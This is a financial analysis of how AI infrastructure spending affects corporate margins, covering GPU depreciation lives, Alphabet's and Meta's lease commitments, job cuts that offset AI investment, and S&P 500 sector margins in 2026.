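Burry's case relies heavily on Nvidia releasing new chips every two to three years, but old chips can keep working after new ones come out. According to Dubach, in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia replied in a memo that its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used and had "meaningful economic value". Burry stood by his analysis. Nvidia has a financial interest in this claim, because customers would pay less for a chip they expected to last only three years.

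Microsoft's record supports longer useful lives for AI chips. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, planned to retire three older types of Nvidia chips in August and September 2023. Nvidia had launched them between 2014 and 2016, which implies seven to nine years of service. Azure scheduled the retirement of another type, the V100, for about seven and a half years after its launch.

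These figures overstate how long an individual chip served, because cloud companies keep buying a type of chip for some time after its launch. A chip that Azure bought two years after launch and retired seven years after launch was in service for five years. Even if a cloud company still offered a type of chip, that doesn't show how many customers were renting it, or at what price.

Rents are better evidence because they show what a customer will pay. Friedman cited old Google TPUs that were fully in use and older chips that an owner had rented out again at 95% of the original price. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, found that current rents for older chips also count against Burry's argument. Oracle raised prices by 20% on renewed contracts for AI chips, which is further evidence against it.

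A chip that was close to worthless after two or three years could not rent for this much, so the shortest lives that Burry proposes look wrong for the chips now reaching that age. But these rents come from a period when cloud companies cannot meet demand. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, warned that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices during a shortage or a glut can mislead. A server bought today and depreciated over six years has to remain useful until 2032, and by then it will be competing with the capacity that companies are now building.

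The past record also covers few AI servers, because most are too new to show whether they will stay useful for as long as the A100 has. If a company's purchases have grown by 75% a year, about 70% of what it bought in the last six years is less than two years old.

According to Rajgopal, Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued at a conference on November 18, 2026, that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. This is plausible for a large cloud company, which can train new models on its newest chips and move less demanding work to older ones. It would be less true of a company whose customers all want the latest chips, or one that is short of electricity and could do more work with the same power by replacing old machines.

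Cooper is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. Accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the period for which a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same machine. Depreciation also covers only the part of the price that the owner doesn't expect to recover by selling. Suppose the company in the example planned to sell its $24 billion of servers for $9 billion after three years. It would record $5 billion of depreciation a year, only $1 billion more than if it kept them for six years and scrapped them.

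Cooper also thinks managers have a reason to estimate asset lives realistically, because an estimate that is too long leads to higher charges later, which they have to explain to investors. That reason is weaker for managers who expect to have left by then, or who expect investors to ignore the charge as a one-off.

Auditors provide some protection, since they check that these estimates are reasonable in annual reports, but a fairly wide range can pass. They accepted both Amazon's estimate of five years for some of its equipment and Alphabet's estimate of six years for most of its servers. Outsiders cannot repeat the check because, as Elder complained, companies publish very little about the age and type of their servers.

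### Problems that remain if the lives are right

All these estimates assume that a server costs the company the same amount in every year of its life. An AI chip is probably worth more when it is new, because customers pay extra for the fastest machines. Rajgopal noted that a company would ideally match depreciation to the value it gets from the chip. One common front-loaded method would charge $6.9 billion of the $24 billion in the first year and $1.1 billion in the sixth. With the same six-year life, the company's first-year margin would be 27.5% instead of 30.4%.

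Cooper is more concerned about how US rules treat buildings. International rules, unlike US rules, require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. If $6 billion of a $16 billion data center went on power and cooling systems that last 12 years, and the rest lasted 25, yearly depreciation would be $0.9 billion. Spreading the whole amount over 25 years would reduce it to $0.64 billion.

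He also criticizes how accounting handles changes in useful life. A company that revises a useful life doesn't restate its past results, but spreads the remaining cost over the remaining years. After two years on a six-year schedule, the company in the example would have $16 billion of server cost left. If it then decided that the servers would last four years rather than six, it would have to charge $8 billion in each of the last two years. That is twice the original annual charge, and more than the $6 billion a year it would have charged had it assumed four years from the start. Overestimating a useful life therefore makes margins look better than the business really is at first, and worse after the correction.

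Even accurate depreciation can be less than the company needs to spend to keep its position. Rajgopal uses Warren Buffett's idea of maintenance spending, the amount a business must invest to protect its sales and competitive standing. Suppose the servers in the example last six years, but the company must spend $8 billion a year on new ones to match rivals' newer machines, just to keep its customers. Staying in business then costs $4 billion a year more than the depreciation on the original servers, a difference equal to 4% of revenue. This seems plausible in AI, where customers quickly move to better models. No company reports how much of its capital expenditure is maintenance, so outsiders can only estimate it.

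### Why write-downs may come late

A company whose servers have lost much of their value may not have to write them down. Under US rules, as Rajgopal explained, it compares their recorded value with the total cash it expects to earn from using and eventually selling them, without discounting that cash for the wait. It reduces the recorded value to what a buyer would pay only if the expected cash is less than the recorded value.

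Suppose the company still has its servers on its books at $12 billion after three years. A buyer would pay $5 billion for them, but the company expects to earn $13 billion from them over their remaining life, so it records no loss. If it lowers that forecast by just $2 billion, to $11 billion, it has to write the servers down to $5 billion. The $7 billion write-down would reduce that year's margin by seven percentage points.

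Companies usually apply the impairment test to groups of assets. At Meta, AI chips earn money together with software, data and a very profitable advertising business, so cash from ads could let the group pass the test even if the AI investments do poorly. The absence of large write-downs so far is therefore weak evidence that the servers have kept their value. A cloud company that rents out a separate group of chips would probably have to record a loss sooner.

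### Leases that have not started

Until the landlord hands over the building, a signed lease appears only in the notes to the accounts, as the sum of all future payments. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, added up these amounts in the latest filings of the five largest spenders and found a total of about $1,304 billion. Meta's total grew 27.5% in one quarter.

Alphabet's commitments for leases that had not yet started grew from $85.2 billion at the end of June to $130.5 billion at the end of September. The leases counted in June start between 2026 and 2031 and last from one to 26 years. Microsoft's will start by the middle of 2034 and Meta's by 2036. Oracle's will all start by May 2029, so it will bear the full cost first.

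Tenants generally pay nothing before the handover, although Alphabet prepaid $835 million on such leases in the first half of 2026. A late handover delays both the rent and the revenue the tenant hoped to earn from the building.

If these leases ran for 15 years on average, the rent would be about $87 billion a year once they had all started. If companies classified all of them as operating leases and revenue stayed at its latest level of about $2 trillion a year, margins would fall by 4.3 percentage points on average.

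If all the leases were finance leases, about 69 cents of each dollar of rent over a 15-year lease would be depreciation and the rest interest, assuming a 5% rate. The average margin would then fall by only about three percentage points. Revenue will probably grow before the last leases start, and the data centers should contribute to that growth.

One of Alphabet's leases will affect profit much sooner. In June it agreed to a short-term lease, starting in the third quarter, with payments of about $5.8 billion. A short-term lease lasts no more than 12 months, so the cost would average at least $1.45 billion a quarter. That is 1.1% of Alphabet's third-quarter revenue, while its adjusted margin fell by about two points from a year earlier. Alphabet did not disclose what it was leasing or the day the lease began, but if the asset is computing capacity, the lease would support the view that renting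 helped to lower the margin.

### Purchase commitments

At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, equal to almost two years of revenue. They cover chips, servers, electricity and video rights, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together with leases and other obligations, they extend beyond 2031. Not all of this spending is for AI.

The effect on profit depends on what Alphabet is buying. If $100 billion of the commitments is for servers, the servers will add $16.7 billion a year to depreciation for six years after they enter service, or 3.3% of Alphabet's annualized third-quarter revenue. If $100 billion is for electricity over ten years, it will add $10 billion a year to expenses as Alphabet uses the power. Components for TPU systems that Alphabet sells will reduce profit only when Alphabet delivers the systems and records the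 sale.

Adding the whole $924 billion in commitments to the cost of today's business would overstate that cost. Much of the money replaces spending that Alphabet would otherwise make later without a contract, and some of it will serve customers who have already signed. But the commitments do reduce Alphabet's freedom to cut spending if demand disappoints. A company with few commitments could protect its margin by buying less, while Alphabet would have to take delivery or negotiate an exit from its contracts.

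### Data centers that other companies own

Investors sometimes set up a separate company that borrows money, builds a data center and rents it to a technology company. The loan is on the builder's balance sheet, and the technology company's cost appears later as rent, which has to cover the builder's interest and its investors' profit.

Alphabet has leases and guarantees with some data center companies whose assets and debts it does not include in its own accounts, because it does not direct the activities that most affect their results. It records these leases as finance leases, so part of their cost will never reduce its operating margin.

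Alphabet also guarantees other companies' rent. A lender may hesitate to finance a data center whose tenant is a young AI company, but if Alphabet promises to pay when the tenant cannot, the lender can rely on Alphabet's credit. At the end of September 2026, these guarantees covered $48.0 billion, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, and Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Rijo put the total at $98.5 billion, including guarantees for power equipment.

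That is the most Alphabet could have to pay. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet can take over the lease and use the data center or rent it to someone else. Its maximum payment also shrinks as tenants pay their rent. At the end of June, when the rent guarantees covered $43.8 billion, Alphabet valued its liability for them at $815 million, or 1.9% of that amount.

The low value is reasonable if defaults are rare and unrelated. But many of the tenants may depend on the same demand for AI computing. If that demand fell sharply, several could default together, when Alphabet had the least use for their data centers. Alphabet records changes in the value of these guarantees in other income, below operating income, so the first losses would not reduce its operating margin. That margin would fall only if Alphabet took over the leases and paid the rent as an operating expense.

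Joint ventures can also keep some AI costs out of a company's operating margin. Alphabet's order backlog of $567.7 billion includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Alphabet's operating income will include the profit on that contract, but Alphabet's share of any loss at Crux would normally go into other income. The contract is 3% of the backlog, so it has little effect on Alphabet's margin today, but the effect would grow if such ventures became common.

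### How far margins could fall

Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2026 should come to about $200 billion. Suppose that 65% of it goes to servers and network equipment with a six-year life and the rest to buildings with a 25-year life. Once everything is in use, depreciation on the year's purchases will be about $24.5 billion a year, or 4.8% of annualized third-quarter revenue. If the equipment lasts only three years, depreciation will be $46 billion a year, or 9.0% of revenue. Alphabet's reported margin already includes some of this depreciation, because part of the equipment is in use.

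Alphabet could realistically absorb the cost through growth in Google Cloud's profit. Google Cloud's operating income, after deducting its own depreciation, was more than $7 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Another year of growth like that would more than cover the charge on a six-year schedule, but not on a three-year one.

Meta has less cloud revenue to offset its AI spending. The next table assumes that Meta spends $31.1 billion a quarter for another year, as it did in the second quarter. This is cautious, since it spent about $35 billion in the third quarter. The table also assumes that 60% of the spending goes to servers and 40% to buildings with a 25-year life, that everything is in use by the end of the year, that no old equipment stops being depreciated, and that Meta's other costs stay the same share of revenue. The shorter lives apply only to the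 new servers.

| Life of new servers | Fall in Meta's margin with flat revenue, in points | Fall if revenue grows by 20%, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 4 years | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 3 years | 11.0 | 7.5 |

Delays in opening data centers would postpone part of the fall, and the fall would be slightly smaller as old servers became fully depreciated. The fall would be larger if Meta shortened the estimated useful lives of servers it already owns.

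The lag matters more here than the dispute over useful lives. If revenue grows 20%, Meta's own assumption of a useful life of five and a half years implies that its margin will fall by 3.6 points, and assuming four years instead adds only 1.7 points to that fall. For depreciation to stay at its second-quarter share of revenue, Meta's revenue would have to grow by about 61% in the year, more than twice the past year's rate. Otherwise, Meta can hold its margin only if other costs, such as pay, grow more slowly than revenue.

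## Whether payroll and other budgets are being cut to pay for AI

Companies are moving money from other work to AI, but at the largest AI spenders the amounts are far too small to pay for the data centers. Meta says its 2026 job cuts help offset its AI investment. The cuts probably save about $3 billion a year, or around 2% of this year's capital expenditure, while the cost of employees' share awards alone has been rising by more than that. Software companies that build few data centers, however, can save enough from job cuts to pay for a large AI program.

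### How job cuts appear in company reports

The simplest evidence is headcount, but it can lag behind the decision to cut jobs. Meta reported 75,472 employees at the end of June 2026, including about 8,000 whom it had already told to leave. Headcount also doesn't measure pay. A company that replaces ten recruiters with two AI researchers may have a larger wage bill.

US companies have not had to report their total spending on pay. The cash flow statement lists the cost of share awards separately, but salaries and cash bonuses are mixed into research, marketing and other expense lines. A new accounting rule will require companies to disclose the pay included in each line, starting with annual reports for 2027.

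Severance usually appears as a restructuring charge, often before the savings begin. If the charge is large enough to matter to investors, the company must file an 8-K within four business days of committing to the plan. The company must describe the plan, the circumstances behind it and the expected cost. It need not estimate the savings or disclose how it will use them, so these filings are much better evidence of the cost of job cuts than of how the savings are spent.

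If a company is cutting costs without moving the money to AI, its total expenses should fall, or at least grow more slowly than before.

### Meta's cut of 8,000 jobs

Meta told employees on April 23, 2026 that it would cut about 10% of its staff on May 20 and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. According to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026), Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, wrote in a memo that the cuts were meant to improve efficiency and "offset the other investments we're making". Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) identified those investments as Meta's heavy spending on AI.

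Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, repeated the explanation to investors six days later. An analyst asked how much of the cut came from AI making employees more efficient and how much from a general need to "stay fit". Li did not give a split (Meta, 2026, transcript). She said Meta didn't know what its best size would be and was inclined to use AI tools to build more products than before. She then pointed to its "very significant investments in infrastructure". Her answer is more consistent with Meta needing the money elsewhere than with AI having made 8,000 employees unnecessary.

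The severance cost $1.18 billion, or about $148,000 per job. Meta has not published the yearly saving, so the table estimates it. In the second quarter of 2025, before the recent jump, share awards alone cost Meta about $254,000 per employee at an annual rate. Salaries, bonuses and benefits add to that, but the people who lost their jobs may have earned less than average. The table therefore gives a range of savings and compares it with $140 billion, the midpoint of the $135–145 billion capital expenditure forecast that Xinhua reported in October.

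| Yearly cost per job | Saving from 8,000 jobs | Share of capital expenditure | Saving including 6,000 unfilled roles | Share of capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $2.4 billion | 1.7% | $4.2 billion | 3.0% |
| $400,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.3% | $5.6 billion | 4.0% |
| $600,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.4% | $8.4 billion | 6.0% |

Meta was not yet paying anyone for the unfilled roles, so leaving them empty keeps expenses from rising but frees no money from the existing budget.

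Even the middle estimate of $3.2 billion a year would add almost nothing in 2026 after severance. If the departing employees' pay stopped at the end of July on average, Meta would save about $1.3 billion by December, barely more than the severance. Much of the saving is also not cash. If half of it came from share awards, Meta would have about $1.6 billion a year in cash for servers, plus any tax it no longer paid on employees' shares.

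Other changes in Meta's plans were much larger. On the same April call, Li raised both ends of the capital expenditure forecast by $10 billion and attributed most of the increase to higher component prices. Those prices had therefore added more than $5 billion to the year's expected spending, which is more than the middle estimate of what the job cuts would save in a year. Meta had also signed cloud and equipment deals in the first quarter that raised its contractual commitments by $107 billion, about 33 times that annual saving.

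Comparing a yearly saving with capital expenditure somewhat understates how much the job cuts contribute, though, because Meta will save the $3.2 billion every year but pays for a server once and uses it for several years. If 60% of this year's $140 billion goes to servers that last five and a half years and the rest to buildings that last 25, the depreciation will come to about $17.5 billion a year, and the job cuts would cover 18% of it. They would also add about 1.2 percentage points to Meta's operating margin at its third-quarter revenue, if Meta spent the money on nothing else.

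So the cuts provide little of the cash needed for construction, but they noticeably improve the margin. On a follow-up call in July, Li called operating cash flow "the primary pillar" of how Meta finances its ambitions, followed by debt and partnerships (Meta, 2026). She did not mention staff savings in that answer.

### Pay has moved toward AI specialists

Meta spent the savings from job cuts on share-based pay. That pay rose 58%, from $4.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $7.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while headcount fell by 1%. At an annual rate, the increase is $11.3 billion, more than three times the middle estimate of the savings.

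Some of that increase may be severance, since companies often let departing employees keep part of their share awards. But even if all $1.18 billion of severance was in shares, share-based pay would still have risen by 34% without it, faster than revenue. Share-based pay had also risen by 45% in the first quarter, before Meta announced the cuts.

According to Meta, Li attributed the growth in pay, excluding severance, to technical hires over the past year, "particularly AI talent". The hiring began well before the layoffs. HR Dive reported that Meta's pay costs were already growing faster in the third quarter of 2025 because of AI hires, and that headcount had reached 78,400, up 8% in a year. Meta had recruited more than 50 AI researchers and engineers before freezing hiring in its AI division in August 2025. Meta (2025) warned in October that a full year of pay for those hires would raise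 its expenses in 2026.

Meta could not easily reverse this increase, because share awards granted in 2025 will keep adding to its expenses for several years.

Meta also moved many of its remaining employees to AI work. Two days before the layoffs, it was reassigning 7,000 people to new groups working on AI agents and apps, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). At $400,000 each, those employees cost $2.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the jobs Meta cut. Reassigning them shifts spending from other work to AI without changing total pay, headcount or the margin, so the financial statements don't show it.

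By the end of September, Meta had 66,000 employees, about 9,500 fewer than in June. The drop was larger than the 8,000 layoffs, so Meta had not yet refilled those jobs with AI staff. Total expenses, excluding legal and severance charges, still rose from $38.4 billion in the second quarter to $41.7 billion in the third. At $400,000 per job a year, the job cuts would have saved at most about $0.8 billion that quarter, so other costs must have risen by considerably more than that.

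Meta left its 2026 expense forecast at $162–169 billion when it announced the job cuts in April. This is weak evidence that it planned to spend the savings on AI, because it may already have included the cuts in the forecast, and severance would have offset nearly all of the first year's savings anyway. The 2027 forecast will be better evidence.

Alphabet's spending on pay has also risen, with less disruption. Its research and development expense grew by about $4.4 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and employee pay accounted for most of the growth. Alphabet has not published how much it saved through voluntary exits and having fewer managers.

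### Reality Labs, marketing and software

Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality and smart glasses division, is the largest project that the company has said it will shrink to make room for AI. AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, gives the division's expected operating loss as $18–19 billion in 2026. Meta plans to reduce that loss to about $15 billion in 2027, a $3–4 billion improvement that would be about equal to the estimated saving from the layoffs.

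None of that improvement has happened yet. Reality Labs lost $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, so the full-year forecast implies a larger loss in the second half. The division's revenue was only $443 million in the third quarter, down 6%, so unless sales of glasses or subscriptions grow very quickly, most of the planned improvement will have to come from lower spending.

Meta's marketing and sales expense grew by 15% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, and its administrative expense, excluding legal charges, grew by about 21%. Both grew more slowly than revenue. If they had kept pace, Meta would have spent about $0.6 billion more in the quarter, or $2.3 billion a year. That is a generous estimate of the money shifted to AI, because a growing company often spends a smaller share of revenue on administration even when it has nothing new to fund.

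The next table adds up these amounts, using $400,000 per job.

| Source at Meta | Yearly amount, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 8,000 jobs cut | 3.2 |
| 6,000 roles left unfilled | 2.4 |
| Smaller loss at Reality Labs in 2027 | 3–4 |
| Marketing and administration growing more slowly than revenue | 2.3 |
| Total | 10.9–11.9 |

The total is probably too high, because some of the jobs Meta cut or left unfilled may have been in Reality Labs or marketing, in which case the table counts them twice. Even so, it is only about 8% of capital expenditure for 2026. HRD's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce* puts last year's capital expenditure at $72.2 billion, so the increase from last year to 2026 is itself about six times the total.

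Meta's research and development spending grew at an annual rate of about $35 billion between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Savings elsewhere in the company could eventually offset about a third of that growth. Moving money internally can therefore pay for a good part of Meta's AI researchers, but not for the machines they use.

Companies could also cut software contracts to pay for AI. A business might cancel a customer-service program because an AI agent does the same job, or buy fewer licenses because it employs fewer people. The buyer's accounts will rarely show this because software bills are included in broader expense lines. The sellers' revenue is more likely to show it, but is hard to interpret. For example, Oracle's software revenue fell by 3% in its latest quarter, which could just as easily reflect customers moving to Oracle's own cloud services as customers freeing up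 money for AI.

### Other companies that cut jobs

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The reasons given in the October memo to staff included reducing bureaucracy and moving resources to Amazon's biggest bets. But two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts that neither money nor, so far, AI had driven the decision, and blamed layers of management that had built up as the company grew. In June 2025 he had written to employees that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

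Microsoft cut about 15,000 jobs in May and July 2025 and talked about removing management layers. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, then told employees that total headcount was roughly unchanged because Microsoft had been hiring elsewhere. The cuts therefore changed whom Microsoft pays, but may have saved little or nothing overall.

If each job costs $250,000 a year, Amazon's cuts would save $7.5 billion a year and Microsoft's $3.75 billion, before counting new hires. Those savings equal 3.4% and 2.2% of the capital expenditure each company forecast for 2026. Meta's proportion is similar, but only Meta said plainly that its cuts were meant to offset investment.

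Savings on staff could matter more at Oracle, where cash is tighter. In March 2026 a Fortune headline described the company as under pressure from more than $100 billion of debt and "massive layoffs". Oracle had announced a restructuring plan in September 2025 that would cost up to $1.6 billion. If it spent all of that on severance, and severance cost the same fraction of a year's pay as in the middle estimate for Meta, the plan would save about $4.3 billion a year. That is 8% of Oracle's capital expenditure in its last financial year and 18% of its negative free cash flow. This rough estimate suggests that Oracle has a stronger financial reason to cut jobs than its larger rivals.

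Several smaller companies have told investors that they were moving money to AI. Workday, which sells personnel and accounting software, announced in February 2025 that it would cut 1,750 jobs, or 8.5% of its staff, and invest more in AI. It expected to pay $230–270 million in restructuring costs. Autodesk, which makes design software, announced 1,350 job cuts the same month and said it would shift resources to its cloud platform and AI. In January 2026 Pinterest said it would cut less than 15% of its staff and shift resources to AI roles and products.

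None of these companies said how much of the saving would go to AI, so the transfer can't be fully checked. But if each job cut saves $250,000 a year, Workday would save about $440 million annually and Autodesk about $340 million, each about 5% of the company's annual revenue at the time. That would pay for a sizable team of AI engineers and a great deal of rented computing, so the stated reason could be true in these cases.

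Block, the payments company, gave a different reason when it cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs in February 2026. It said AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. This claim is about AI replacing work, and it could be true even if Block spent very little on AI.

### Whether AI is an excuse for layoffs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only layoffs that a company announced and for which it named AI as the reason. It excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and it relies on the companies' stated reasons without verifying them.

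Skeptics think companies are attributing ordinary cost-cutting to AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, accepted that industries such as marketing and customer service were losing jobs but warned against blaming automation alone, because there is little evidence that generative AI has made workplaces more productive. One analysis he cited found that people who used AI at work worked 90 minutes more a day than those who did not. A year earlier, Goldman had found AI's role in layoffs "modest and unproven" across the broader economy, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*.

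Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks job-cut announcements, argued in April that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" being replaced. Evidence that AI cannot yet do the work does not refute this claim about budgets, because a company can lay off people whose work it still needs if it would rather spend the money on chips.

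The skeptics' case also assumes that companies benefit from attributing layoffs to AI, but investors do not seem to reward this much. Slashdot's *Wall Street Has Stopped Rewarding 'Strategic' Layoffs* summarized a Goldman analysis which found that share prices fell an average of 2% after recent layoff announcements, including those that companies attributed to automation and AI. Companies that cited restructuring did worse. Citing AI might still be better than admitting to weak sales, though investors may have suspected weak sales whatever reason companies gave.

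Companies have recently attributed fewer job cuts to AI. Challenger's firm counted a record 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Market and economic conditions have overtaken AI as the most common reason given for cuts this year. Fewer companies may have been cutting jobs because of AI, or the explanation may have become less attractive, and the count does not show which. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects a larger wave of AI layoffs later.

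The drop counts against the idea that layoffs are an important source of money for data centers. Capital expenditure at the largest builders reached a record in the third quarter, just as announcements of AI-related job cuts dwindled. Savings from earlier layoffs would have continued, but the builders evidently did not need new layoffs to fund each new round of spending.

Meta is a useful case for judging the excuse theory because some ordinary explanations for layoffs do not fit it. Its revenue was growing by 28%, so it was not cutting jobs because of weak sales. It may have hired too many people in 2025, which could explain part of the cut. But correcting overhiring would not explain why Meta moved 7,000 other employees to AI work at the same time, or why it let share-based pay rise so fast. Meta seems to have been sincere about where the money was going, though its word "offset" greatly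 exaggerates how much of its AI spending the layoffs could cover.

Across the economy as a whole, the savings from job cuts are also much smaller than the increase in AI investment. If each of the 208,000 jobs in Goldman's count had cost $150,000 a year, and no employer had rehired, employers would save about $31 billion a year in total. Goldman estimates that investment in AI hardware in the United States is running $697 billion above its 2022 level. The job cuts would cover that increase only if each job had cost about $3.4 million a year.

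## Margins at companies that buy AI rather than build it

Most profitable companies build no data centers and buy AI as software or rented computing. Their profit margins have not generally fallen to fund this spending. Analysts expected large US companies outside the technology and energy sectors to have about the same net profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, excluding a large tax charge at Meta. AI bills at these companies are mostly small compared with the effects of ordinary changes in wages, prices and interest rates. The clearest exceptions are software companies, which pay for computing each time a customer uses an AI feature, and device makers, which pay more for memory chips because of demand from data centers.

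### Net margins by sector

The data company FactSet tracks net margins for the S&P 500 and its eleven sectors. *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026) gives analysts' third-quarter forecasts as of September 4. The last three rows of the table are calculated from its figures for profit, growth and margins.

| Net margin, % | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| Information technology | 27.5 | 32.1 |
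| Energy | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| Financials | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| S&P 500 without technology | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| S&P 500 without technology and energy | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Same, without Meta's 2025 tax charge | 11.6 | 11.7 |

The technology sector accounts for about half of the expected rise in the index's margin. Part of that contribution comes from the sector's growing share of the index's revenue, which rose from 12% to 15%. This shift would have added half a point to the average margin even if no company had become more profitable.

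Energy companies earned more because oil cost 25% more than a year earlier, which has nothing to do with AI. Meta stays in the last rows because FactSet counts it under communication services. Its tax charge made the 2025 figure unusually low, as did a loss of $44.37 a share at EchoStar, a satellite and wireless company. Removing EchoStar's loss as well would turn the last row's tiny rise into a small fall.

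Actual results seem to have been close to these forecasts. In October FactSet reported that the index's third-quarter net margin was the second-highest in more than 15 years, as Butters had expected. It also found that profits were growing more slowly at the seven technology giants than at the other 493 companies. But the 493 include the memory chip maker Micron and the oil companies, so their faster growth is weaker evidence of broad prosperity than it seems.

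The second quarter's record margin of 17.0% is a worse guide, because it was inflated by Alphabet's investment gains and by $53.4 billion of other income at Amazon, mainly from its stake in Anthropic (FactSet, *Earnings Insight*, 2026). Without those two companies, the margin was 15.0%, according to First Trust's *Factoid* (2026). Dhillon's *S&P 500 Earnings Insight* (2026) used data from a different provider, LSEG, and reported a record of nearly 15.0% for the same season. The two providers probably treated the investment gains differently.

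The S&P 500's net margin can reach a record while margins fall at many companies. *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years* (Butters, 2026) reports that the index's net margin reached 13.2% in the last quarter of 2025, though only four sectors had higher margins than a year earlier. Butters reported another record for the first quarter of 2026, when five sectors had higher margins. For the third quarter, analysts expected margins to rise in six sectors and fall in five.

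The expected falls in net margin were small, though, with the largest, 0.7 points, in financials. At a 21% tax rate, a one-point drop in operating margin lowers net margin by about 0.8 points, so analysts did not expect any sector to lose a full point of operating margin, whether to AI or anything else. Some companies within a sector could still have lost much more.

### Why chip profits flatter the average

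Profit growth is concentrated in a few companies. *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that ten stocks would supply more than two-thirds of the S&P 500's third-quarter profit growth, and that Micron and Nvidia alone would supply more than one-third. Butters' figures imply that the combined quarterly profits of the index's chip companies would rise by about $76 billion in a year, to $136 billion.

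Much of that money comes from the companies building data centers, and buyers record the expense later than sellers record the profit. Suppose Nvidia sells a server chip for $60,000 that cost $20,000 to make. It records $40,000 of profit at once. The buyer spreads the $60,000 over six years, so its profit falls by only $10,000 in the first year. Not counting any revenue from the chip, the two companies together report $30,000 more profit that year and $10,000 less in each of the next five. So AI spending raises the index's average margin while chip purchases are growing quickly, and will lower it later unless the chips bring in enough revenue.

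Companies outside this small group are still doing reasonably well. Profits in the index were expected to grow by 10% without the ten largest contributors, according to *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망* (정, 2026), a Korean report on a Wall Street Journal analysis. The ten include Exxon Mobil and Chevron, so higher oil prices don't explain this growth.

Government profit figures cover private companies as well as those in the index. Phillips reported that after-tax corporate profits in the second quarter were 18.2% higher than a year earlier, and that margins across the economy were among the highest on record. These figures exclude gains on shares, so Alphabet's and Amazon's paper profits do not inflate them. They also use the government's estimate of depreciation instead of companies' own, so the dispute about how long servers last affects them less. But they include chipmakers' profits.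 Estrada (2026), in *Record corporate profits*, relayed a warning that profits, at 13.4% of GDP, may be hard to sustain.

In late 2025, analysts forecast a net margin of 13.7% for the second quarter of 2026, according to FactSet. Companies achieved 15.0%, even excluding Alphabet and Amazon. If AI costs were reducing buyers' margins across the economy, other factors more than offset them.

### How large an AI bill would have to be

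A company with $10 billion of revenue, 20,000 employees and an operating margin of 15% would see its margin fall to 14% if its annual AI bill rose by $100 million without raising revenue or reducing other costs. That increase is $5,000 a year per employee, enough to buy each of them about 14 subscriptions at $30 a month.

Any financial benefit from AI raises the amount the company can spend on it before its margin falls by a percentage point. If AI cut other costs by $60 million, the AI bill would have to reach $160 million to lower the margin that much. If AI instead brought in $200 million of new revenue, with 50 cents of other costs on each dollar, the bill would have to reach $172 million.

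AI spending lowers a company's margin from one year to the next only if it rises as a share of revenue. A company that spent 1% of revenue on AI last year and spends 1% this year has the same margin, other things being equal, even if the spending is wasteful.

A few heavy users can raise the cost enough to affect the margin. Suppose 2,000 of the employees are software engineers, and the company budgets $500 a month for each of them to use AI agents, or $12 million a year. If the agents run for hours at a time and the bill doubles, the company badly overruns its AI budget but loses only 0.12 points of margin. If the cost reaches $4,000 a month per engineer, the bill is $96 million a year and the margin is 0.84 points lower than planned. An overrun can therefore be a serious problem for the head of technology long before it is large enough for shareholders to notice.

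The same bill matters more to a company with a thin margin. Losing one percentage point of margin would reduce operating income by a fifteenth at the company in the example, but by a quarter at a retailer with a 4% margin.

### Banks, a retailer and a consulting company

Large banks are among the few AI buyers that publish technology budgets. They also report an efficiency ratio, which is operating costs, excluding loan losses, divided by revenue. A lower ratio is better, and an extra cost equal to 1% of revenue raises it by one percentage point. The table compares spending with each company's revenue for 2024 or the closest financial year. The Walmart bill in the table is hypothetical.

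| | Yearly spending | Share of revenue, % | Change in ratio or margin over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $2 billion on AI | 1.1 | Efficiency ratio from 55% to 52% |
| Bank of America | $4 billion on new technology, including AI | 3.9 | Efficiency ratio from 67% to 66% |
| Walmart | $0.76 billion on AI subscriptions | 0.1 | Operating margin from 4.2% to 4.3% |
| Accenture | About $1 billion on AI | 1.5 | Adjusted margin from 15.4% to 15.5% |

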